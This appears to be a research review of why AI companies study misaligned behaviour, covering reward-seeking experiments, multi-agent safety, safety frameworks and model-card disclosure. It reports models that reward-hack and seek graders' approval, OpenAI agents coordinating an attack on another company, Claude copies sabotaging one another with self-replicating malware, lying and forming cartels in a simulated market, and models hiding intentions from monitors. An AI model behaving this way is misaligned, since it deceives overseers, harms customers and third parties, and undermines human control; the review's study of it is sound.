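The documents had to set the two preferences against each other because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three model organisms, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each one was trying to please. They also tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, after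 training it to reward-hack. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results don't show that the version of o3 OpenAI sold behaved this way, because the tested versions had no safety training. The trend also varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect when it applied the method to Olmo 3, an openly documented model from outside these companies. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how a company trains its models, but it isn't limited to OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

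In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across training environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 training attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 kinds, but only one chance if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. In it, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at first. Companies want varied training because it makes agents useful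 for more kinds of work, so the problem may grow as the product improves.

Both studies have first authors from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, so the 2024 count would have included the studies only if a developer had posted them on its website. Four of the second study's seven authors are from Apollo, and the other three are from OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. According to a note, the research agenda is that of the Apollo authors alone. Still, the o3 experiment was possible only because OpenAI provided unreleased versions of its model.

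### Multi-agent safety

When AI systems interact, they may fail to cooperate, collude against people's interests, or together cause an outcome none of them was aiming at. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacting to one another helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

Forecasters in 2024 expected companies to become more interested in multi-agent risks as they sold agents that had to deal with other agents. But the forecasters thought blame for shared failures might remain unclear, which would weaken the pressure on any one company. Companies might also need to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns.

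Google DeepMind continued its existing work on the subject. It published a framework for understanding these interactions in 2025 and later studied the traps that agents may meet online. On 11 June, its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a research fund of up to $10 million, offered jointly with the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. Grants of up to $1 million go to independent or academic researchers, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Technion's funding notice, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), names another Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, as an inspiration for the fund.

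In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers presented evidence of the agents' behaviour at a security conference in August. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that one cause was training agents to work as subordinates of another agent, which made them more willing to defer to each other.

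By late August, Anthropic had also published experiments on groups of agents. In one, it told several copies of Claude to convert a shared codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. In a simulated market called Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

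Companies still do little routine testing of groups of AI agents. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

The forecast's accuracy has depended on who owns the agents. All the agents in the July attack were OpenAI's, so there was little doubt about which company was responsible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* points out that most teams of agents today also work for a single owner. A developer now has strong reasons to study how its own agents behave together.

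The forecast mostly holds for harms between different companies' agents, which are closer to what Delaney and colleagues had in mind. Google DeepMind's fund is evidence against it, but the fund is small and pays outsiders to do the research. Governments also pay for some of this research. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, discusses agents that operate across organisations.

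### Safety by design

Developers mostly judge a model safe if they test it for dangerous behaviour and don't find enough to worry them. But no set of tests can cover every situation in which the model will be used. Researchers in safety by design want stronger grounds for confidence and are willing to replace today's methods of building AI to get them.

One proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would require a mathematical proof that a system's risk is below a set limit. In another, agent foundations, researchers try to define ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" precisely enough to build on. A third would model an AI system closely on the human brain, in the hope that its values would be more human.

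Delaney and colleagues expected companies not to pursue this work because it would take a long time and wouldn't improve products soon. A system with a proof of safety might also be less capable at first. Regulators couldn't easily demand the research either, because nobody yet knows how to build such systems. If someone succeeded, regulators might then require them.

Most of the known funding comes from elsewhere. ARIA backed guaranteed safe AI with £59 million, several times the size of the multi-agent fund. But public or charitable backing doesn't guarantee that research will continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit and long a leading supporter of agent foundations, moved away from that research because it doubted results would come in time.

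Arb Research describes no comparable programme at any developer. The closest is probably Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies how a system's design affects its incentives. Its work overlaps with agent foundations but is a small part of the company's safety research. The forecast has therefore held up, but it was an easy one, because companies had published only two papers in this area by mid-2024 and were likely to continue doing very little.

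### Why companies studied misaligned behaviour anyway

A commercial explanation is that reward hacking began to damage products. Companies now sell agents that write software, and a customer gains nothing from an agent that makes the tests pass without fixing the program. Højmark and colleagues cite METR, which detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Delaney and colleagues had similarly expected companies to study power-seeking more once their models began to seek power, but didn't apply this reasoning to model organisms.

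*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that strange reasoning in o3 alarmed OpenAI and prompted it to publish a warning about one way of training such models. If this is right, a fault in a product led directly to a safety paper.

But product damage explains research on reward hacking better than research on reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes them with the example of a model that could cheat on a test but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. The model is seeking reward without hacking, and the customer still gets working code. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking with choices that don't affect how the program runs, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. A company concerned only with this year's sales would have little reason to fund such measurements.

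The values of founders and staff explain this better. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described reward hacking in December 2016, years before the company sold a chatbot. Managers may also have limited control over what researchers study. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". Developers also differ more than shared incentives would suggest. Arb Research lists 21 safety outputs for Anthropic, 6 for Meta and none for xAI, although their products and customers also differ. The effect of these values is limited even at the developers most committed to safety. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five developers it compares.

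A change of staff at OpenAI is a partial test of whether its research on misaligned behaviour depended on a few committed people. In 2024, the company disbanded its Superalignment team, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, went to Anthropic. OpenAI still published at least three papers on misaligned behaviour in 2025. This favours the commercial explanation, though many researchers with similar concerns stayed.

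Publishing may also help a company hire. Delaney and colleagues suggested that impressive interpretability research attracts technical staff, and a clever experiment on deception could do the same. This motive is hard to separate from staff values, because the research impresses recruits who already care about the problem. Even a company that doesn't care about the problem might publish such research to hire them.

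Finally, a developer that wants stricter rules, perhaps because it could meet them more easily than its rivals, could support its case with evidence that models are dangerous. There is little direct evidence for this motive, and it conflicts with the 2024 forecast's assumption that companies would rather avoid the regulation such findings might bring.

The fear of negligence claims may have been reasonable even though it didn't stop the research. Companies can reduce the legal risk by testing versions that aren't for sale, as Højmark and colleagues did, since a victim would still have to show that the product behaved the same way. But a developer that knows its training method encourages a dangerous behavior can't easily claim later that the behavior was a surprise.

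Better evidence could separate these motives.

| Possible reason | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Product damage | Research increases after customers complain, product teams help pay for it, and it stops once the fault is fixed |
| Hiring | New staff name the papers as a reason for joining, and companies publish less when they stop recruiting |
| Staff values | A topic follows its researchers when they change companies, and work continues with no commercial use in sight |
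| Policy | Papers appear shortly before important votes, lobbyists cite them, and results that would support unwelcome rules stay private |

On current evidence, much of the growth in this research since 2024 probably happened because the problems it studies damage companies' products. Employees' values better explain why the research began so early and why it includes questions with no immediate use.

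### What the forecasts mean for funders

Delaney and colleagues wrote partly for governments and philanthropists, who might waste money by duplicating work that companies were going to do anyway. Also, if outsiders pay for research that a company needs, the company may spend less of its own money on it.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. If it funds research on reward hacking in coding agents, companies might cut their own spending on the problem by $9 million, so the grant would add only $1 million of research. If it instead funds research on how different companies' agents interact, companies might cut their spending by only $2 million, and the grant would add $8 million. Reward hacking research would have to be more than eight times as valuable per dollar to be the better choice. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much companies actually cut their spending in response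 to such grants.

An early grant might also lead companies to spend more on research. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would take up research on controlling untrusted AI if outsiders first showed that it was promising. Outside research still has some value when a company has done the same work, because the company may keep its results secret or have reasons to present them favourably.

The forecasts show how quickly a research gap can close. In 2024, a grant to study how one developer's agents behave as a group would have filled an obvious gap, but developers now have their own reasons to fund that work. They still have much less reason to fund safety by design, research on harms between different companies' agents, or independent attempts to repeat their results. Repeating a result can be cheap. An attempt by vigji to reproduce the o3 finding on Olmo 3 began as a project on a training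 course.

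## Safety frameworks: the risks for which companies set thresholds

Safety frameworks should reflect a company's incentives more directly than research papers do, because executives, directors and lawyers approve the frameworks. A framework is closer to a promise, while papers record what the company's staff chose to investigate.

Given the four incentives, we would expect frameworks to concentrate on weapons and cyberattack, the only risks that scored the maximum on both regulation and reputation. We would also expect companies to say little about their own leaders abusing AI, which had one of the lowest total scores.

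### What the 2026 frameworks cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one for legal compliance. The voluntary frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in August 2026. The compliance frameworks are Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. For the other companies, the table uses Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

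The last two columns show the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which METR (2025) set out in a template for companies, and in California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely, so the two share a column.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
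| Cyberattack | Legal framework only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a main category | Not a main category | Not a main category | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named | Legal framework only, with no thresholds | Yes, exploratory | Not a main category | Yes | Yes | No |

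All five companies cover weapons and loss of control, and all five cover cyberattack somewhere. None of them makes hallucination, bias, emotional dependence, job loss, copyright or energy use a main category. As with labellers' pay, this is only weak evidence that the companies neglect these risks, because the frameworks are meant for catastrophes.

The weapons thresholds are the most detailed. A model reaches the first of Anthropic's two if it could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that might cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. OpenAI has two similar levels, one for models that could help novices with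 known threats and one for models that could help experts with new ones.

Nuclear weapons get less attention, although they are at least as dangerous. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI lists them only as a subject for further research. In its legal framework, it explains that much of the necessary information is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment. The difficulty of testing and these physical obstacles explain the lighter coverage better than any of the four incentives.

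Cyberattack fits the prediction less well. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and its "Critical" threshold covers one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, even though cyberattack is one of the risks that developers have most reason to study. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic itself pointed out that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic does cover cyberattack in its legal framework, so it isn't ignoring the risk.

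### Whether companies or lawmakers chose the categories first

Companies mostly set thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control before the EU code and SB 53, which both date from the second half of 2025. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind was third, in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it similarly argued that the bill would formalise what it and many rivals already did.

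Officials also had some early influence. The US executive order that named weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control came out in October 2023, after Anthropic's first policy but before OpenAI's. Most companies published their frameworks only after promising to do so at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The effect of later rules is easiest to see at xAI, which revised its framework twice in less than a year. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) covered two risks, malicious use and loss of control. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) added a statement of compliance with California's SB 53 but kept the same two categories. The June 2026 version follows the EU code and gives harmful manipulation its own category.

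Meta, by comparison, declined to sign the EU code in 2025. Its 2026 framework focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and leaves manipulation out of its main categories. Two companies are too few to establish a rule. Anthropic signed the code, but when it announced its legal framework in December 2025, it listed weapons, cyberattack, sabotage and loss of control without mentioning manipulation.

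This history makes the framework's score for regulatory salience harder to interpret. If lawmakers copy a company's list of risks, the law and the company's research will match even though the law caused none of the research. Companies still supply such lists. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation built around four categories: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. If Congress adopted that list, federal law would closely match Anthropic's priorities and leave out manipulation.

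The laws and the frameworks also define catastrophe in a way that favours sudden events. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a model escaping control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as one catastrophe, even if each were clearly traceable to the product.

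### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion is the one risk that a leading company tracked, dropped and later took up again. OpenAI included it as a category in its first framework in 2023. In April 2025, it replaced that framework with one that left persuasion out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the new version as having a sharper focus on specific risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

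The new framework sets five conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which the AI capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** a test exists, or OpenAI can build one, that closely follows the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
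- **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after the triggering event.

A diffuse harm can qualify as severe and still fail other criteria. Suppose a chatbot has 400 million users and, over five years, draws one in every 20,000 of them into a delusion that gravely damages their health. That is 20,000 people, well above the threshold for severity. But the harm builds up slowly, and the company could change the chatbot in the second year, so it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. It may not be net new, because cults and confidence tricksters did similar damage before 2021. The harm is also hard to measure, since an afternoon's test would reveal little about effects over five years.

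Cybersecurity meets the conditions more easily because an attack on a power grid, for example, has an identifiable victim and an immediate effect. A company can also test whether a model finds the flaws such an attack would exploit.

However, OpenAI could have kept at least one form of persuasion on its list without changing any of the five conditions. Its wording allows a new scale or a lower cost to make an outcome "net new". A government could run propaganda in 2021, but it couldn't cheaply hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of 50 million voters. The result of a manipulated election might also be very hard to reverse.

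OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. It expanded on this argument in 2026, writing that monitoring after release may be a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a propaganda campaign needs accounts, an audience and a way to reach it, and a test of the model alone covers none of these.

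The main objection is that monitoring starts only once people are using the model. OpenAI may find out who is running a campaign this way, but it can't find out before a release whether the new model is much more persuasive than the last one. It also can't monitor people who download one of its open models and run it on their own computers. And a company can both test a model before release and monitor its use afterwards.

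Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a category in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). So pre-release testing is at least possible, although Google DeepMind still calls its threshold exploratory. It agrees with OpenAI that manipulation does its damage more slowly than other risks, but it treats this as a reason to limit costly security measures rather than to drop the category.

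OpenAI returned to the subject in its legal framework of May 2026, which covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate the public. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how it meets new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The legal framework has three levels of danger each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, a risk OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess.

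The timing supports the explanation that regulation drew companies' attention to manipulation. The EU code named manipulation in July 2025, Google DeepMind added it two months later, and OpenAI and xAI followed in 2026. But OpenAI had tracked persuasion in 2023, when no rule required it to, so regulation can't explain why the company started. It is unclear from the record whether OpenAI stopped because persuasion was hard to measure, because tests slowed its releases, or because it thought the danger was smaller. The law seems to have been enough to get the risk named again, but not to get a threshold set for it.

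### How much the companies promise

A company can name a risk in its framework and still commit to very little about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 12 companies. The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, then combined the scores into a weighted overall percentage.

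Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. The low scores are therefore not due only to criteria that no company can meet.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
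| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. AI companies could adopt governance methods that other industries have long used, without waiting for new science. Even the best companies score poorly on analysing risks, but perhaps because some of the methods for that don't exist yet.

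Most companies scored near zero on finding risks that nobody has yet identified. They choose a few categories, such as weapons and cyberattack, and test for those. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google DeepMind attributed its choice of categories to "early research" without describing a formal method. Meta's 2026 framework provides for workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind says it is still looking for other risk areas. But if a company searches only for dangers already on its list, its later tests will tend to make the list look complete.

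The measures for loss of control were also weak. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to describe open research problems instead of safeguards. The 2026 frameworks are more specific in places. OpenAI now describes three levels of danger, though it still calls most of them exploratory. The second level includes a model that can reliably hide its intentions from people who monitor its reasoning. Google DeepMind has a new threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, calls this wording notably vague and says it isn't clear which tests would determine whether a model meets the threshold.

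This weakness is surprising given the many recent papers on deception and reward-seeking. Companies may be better at demonstrating misaligned behaviour than at preventing it. They may also be more willing to publish an experiment, which commits them to nothing, than to set a threshold that could one day stop a product launch.

A score for written commitments shows how much outsiders could hold a company to, but not what the company does. A developer might test its models carefully despite having a thin framework, or ignore an excellent one. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another team might have chosen different criteria or weights. They reduced this last problem by publishing the quotation and reasoning behind each judgement so readers can check them.

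The scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all issued new frameworks since. Anthropic's has changed a great deal. The company used to commit to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the stricter recommendations on its own, because if a cautious company stopped, careless ones might take the lead. This is a serious argument, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm promises to check.

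Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader assessment, also ranked Anthropic first overall, but put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. xAI had adopted the EU code's full list of risks in its framework that same summer, so naming more risks doesn't necessarily make a company safer.

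SB 53 may even discourage clear promises, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A company that promises to run a particular test on every model within 30 days can break that promise by being a day late, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "as appropriate" in most frameworks, often at important points such as the decision to pause development. These phrases were common before the law took effect, so the fines didn't cause companies to adopt them, but the fines do give companies a reason to keep them.

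Separate legal frameworks could serve the same purpose by letting a company keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document. Anthropic gives a more innocent reason, that it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most important. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework argues the separation was unnecessary and tentatively praises the company for keeping a single document.

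### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to appear first inside AI companies, because models there could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Customers can't complain about a model they haven't used, and product fit gives a company only a limited reason to investigate dangers that don't disrupt its own work.

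At least four of the five companies now say something about internal use. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

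Google DeepMind applies its safeguards against misalignment to "high-risk" internal uses as well as public releases. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires safeguards on a model's use only when it releases the model externally. An employee, subject to the company's ordinary security controls, could therefore have access to dangerous abilities that the company would block for a customer.

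OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models only "in some cases", when the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Its voluntary framework goes further by requiring safeguards during development at the Critical level, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from 2025, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers the safeguards against misalignment, so their use depends largely on where OpenAI sets the High threshold for cybersecurity.

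These rules have already applied to a real model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. A company that wanted to hide unfavourable findings about its internal models would have been unlikely to disclose this one so quickly, though customers also learned from the announcement that a very capable model was coming.

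Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". SB 53 partly explains this interest, because it requires companies to describe how they manage internal models and to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make. But Anthropic also did some of this work voluntarily. In February 2026, it published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold that required one. Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming difficult and depended too much on subjective judgement.

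Most of these promises still let the company decide which internal uses count as risky. If it decides that a model is no more dangerous than earlier ones, outsiders may not learn that the model exists.

### Abuse by the company's own leaders

As expected from the four incentives, none of the five companies makes abuse of AI by its own leaders a main risk category. Leaders could secretly bias a model, or they could use an unrestricted version to gain power over rivals or a government.

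The frameworks discuss insiders mainly as employees who might steal a model or tamper with it. OpenAI screens its staff, monitors for unusual activity and runs models in closed environments. Google DeepMind says background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by insiders and that it doesn't need further measures at present, though its stronger security standard includes checking training data for signs of tampering. In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, partly because few employees would be capable of stealing a model. These measures would do little to stop a chief executive who can authorise the access or change the rules.

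Anthropic's current policy comes closest to addressing the problem. It recommends that, if AI could automate AI research, developers limit the ability of all insiders, "up to and including the company’s CEO", to get around internal rules on how they may use the models. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't. For that stage, Anthropic's own plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. The AI would also look for training that departs from the constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. A secret attempt to make a model loyal to one person might show up in these logs, provided that person couldn't control who read them.

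Company leaders usually have the final say on safety decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that can ask for an external review. At OpenAI, leadership can reject an internal safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Meta plans to let employees report dangers anonymously, but the reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as well as to a compliance team. An employee who suspected either official might hesitate to report.

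A less suspicious explanation for the shortage of commitments is that companies build frameworks around thresholds for what a model can do, while this risk depends mainly on who controls the model. A chief executive could abuse a fairly ordinary model, so no test score marks the point where the danger begins. Companies could still limit access, keep tamper-proof records and allow outside inspection without such a test. Anthropic's recommendation shows that a company can describe controls on its own leaders in some detail, even though it hasn't yet committed to adopting them.

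## Model cards, system cards and interviews with developers

The cards and reports that companies publish with each model are a better guide than safety frameworks to how companies treat bias, pollution or the pay of data labellers, because the frameworks concern catastrophes. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Reuel and colleagues collected what developers had published at the release of 186 models, from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. They added 248 later sources, most of them tests by outsiders, and interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

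They looked for seven kinds of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance, such as worse answers in less common languages;
- environmental cost;
- privacy, including whether a model leaks personal data it was trained on;
- the financial cost of building and running the model;
- the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

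The study's seven topics do not include weapons, cyberattack or misaligned behaviour. Reuel and colleagues also excluded reports by testers such as METR, because these dealt with dangers outside those topics. A company could therefore publish a long report on biological weapons and still score zero on all seven topics.

### A scale for detail

Each document got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic, depending on how specific it was. The examples below are invented.

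| Score | What earns it | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only a general remark | "We want our model to treat everyone fairly." |
| 1 | A vague mention of testing | "We check our model for bias before release." |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model gave stereotyped answers to 6% of the questions on a standard bias test." |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test, with its limits | The same 6%, plus the prompts, who judged the answers and which social groups the test leaves out |

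The rules for environmental and financial cost were slightly easier. A developer earned a 1 for giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, that let a reader estimate the cost. It earned a 2 for giving an actual figure and a 3 for also explaining how it calculated it.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. In 390 cases, two of them scored the same item independently. They gave the same score 85% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but they measure how much a developer discloses rather than how good its tests are, so a thorough description of a bad test can earn a 3.

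A developer that admitted it had not tested for something would have scored 0, the same as one that said nothing about it. Reuel and colleagues found no such admissions.

### How much companies report

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 on the scale, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference because developers' release documents scored 0 for any topic they omitted, whereas an outside evaluation entered the dataset only if somebody had carried one out. The 0.77 appears to include reports that developers published later, which tend to be more detailed. The quarterly figures for release documents alone average about 0.56.

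The table distinguishes missing topics from those covered in little detail. The averages in its third column are calculated from the quarterly scores and counts of missing topics that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Impact | Releases that reported anything | Average score of those | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 1.2 | 164 |
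| Environmental cost | 41% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias | 33% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Labour | 8% | 1.5 | 0 |

When developers reported on a topic, they averaged 1.7, so leaving out the zeros closes more than half of the gap with outsiders. In a statistical model that adjusted for company, country and year, developers' reports were still much less detailed on six of the seven topics, but the model included the zeros and so has the same weakness. No comparison was possible on labour, because the dataset contains no outside evaluations of it.

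If a developer doesn't report on bias or hate speech, outsiders can test for them, since they only need access to the model. They can find out much less about labour, or about energy use when the developer hasn't said how much computing it used. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models. The dataset has 127 outside results on sensitive content for Google's models but only 6 for those of Ai2, an American non-profit. Anthropic's release documents gave no information on environmental impact, and no outsider in the dataset had evaluated it.

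### Changes over time

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report less than they used to, especially about the environment and bias. The trend is more complicated when their quarterly scores are grouped into longer periods.

| Date of release | Models | Bias | Environmental cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 27 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
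| First half of 2024 | 33 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Second half of 2024 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| First half of 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Environmental reporting fell steeply after 2022, recovered a little in late 2024 and then fell again. Bias reporting held up until mid-2024, then dropped to about a third of its earlier level in the second half of the year. The drop began too early for the change of US administration to have caused it, as with the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, though politics may have prolonged it.

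Part of the change could come from the many new developers with thin documentation that entered the market. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. Meta published detailed bias tests for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions for its latest model in the data. Google and Anthropic show similar declines.

Bias and privacy scores both rose in the third quarter of 2025, but the quarter has only 11 models, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend. The privacy scores total 7 points, which could have come from just three documents. Still, the rise is a reason not to assume, without newer data, that the earlier decline continued into 2026.

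Developers also publish some results late. About 13% of the first-party results in the dataset appeared after the model's release. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, when customers had long since chosen it. Information on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came six to 18 months late.

A broader measure of openness gives a similar result, but it is weak evidence about risk reporting. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). However, CRFM had added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time, so a lower average need not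 mean that any company disclosed less than before.
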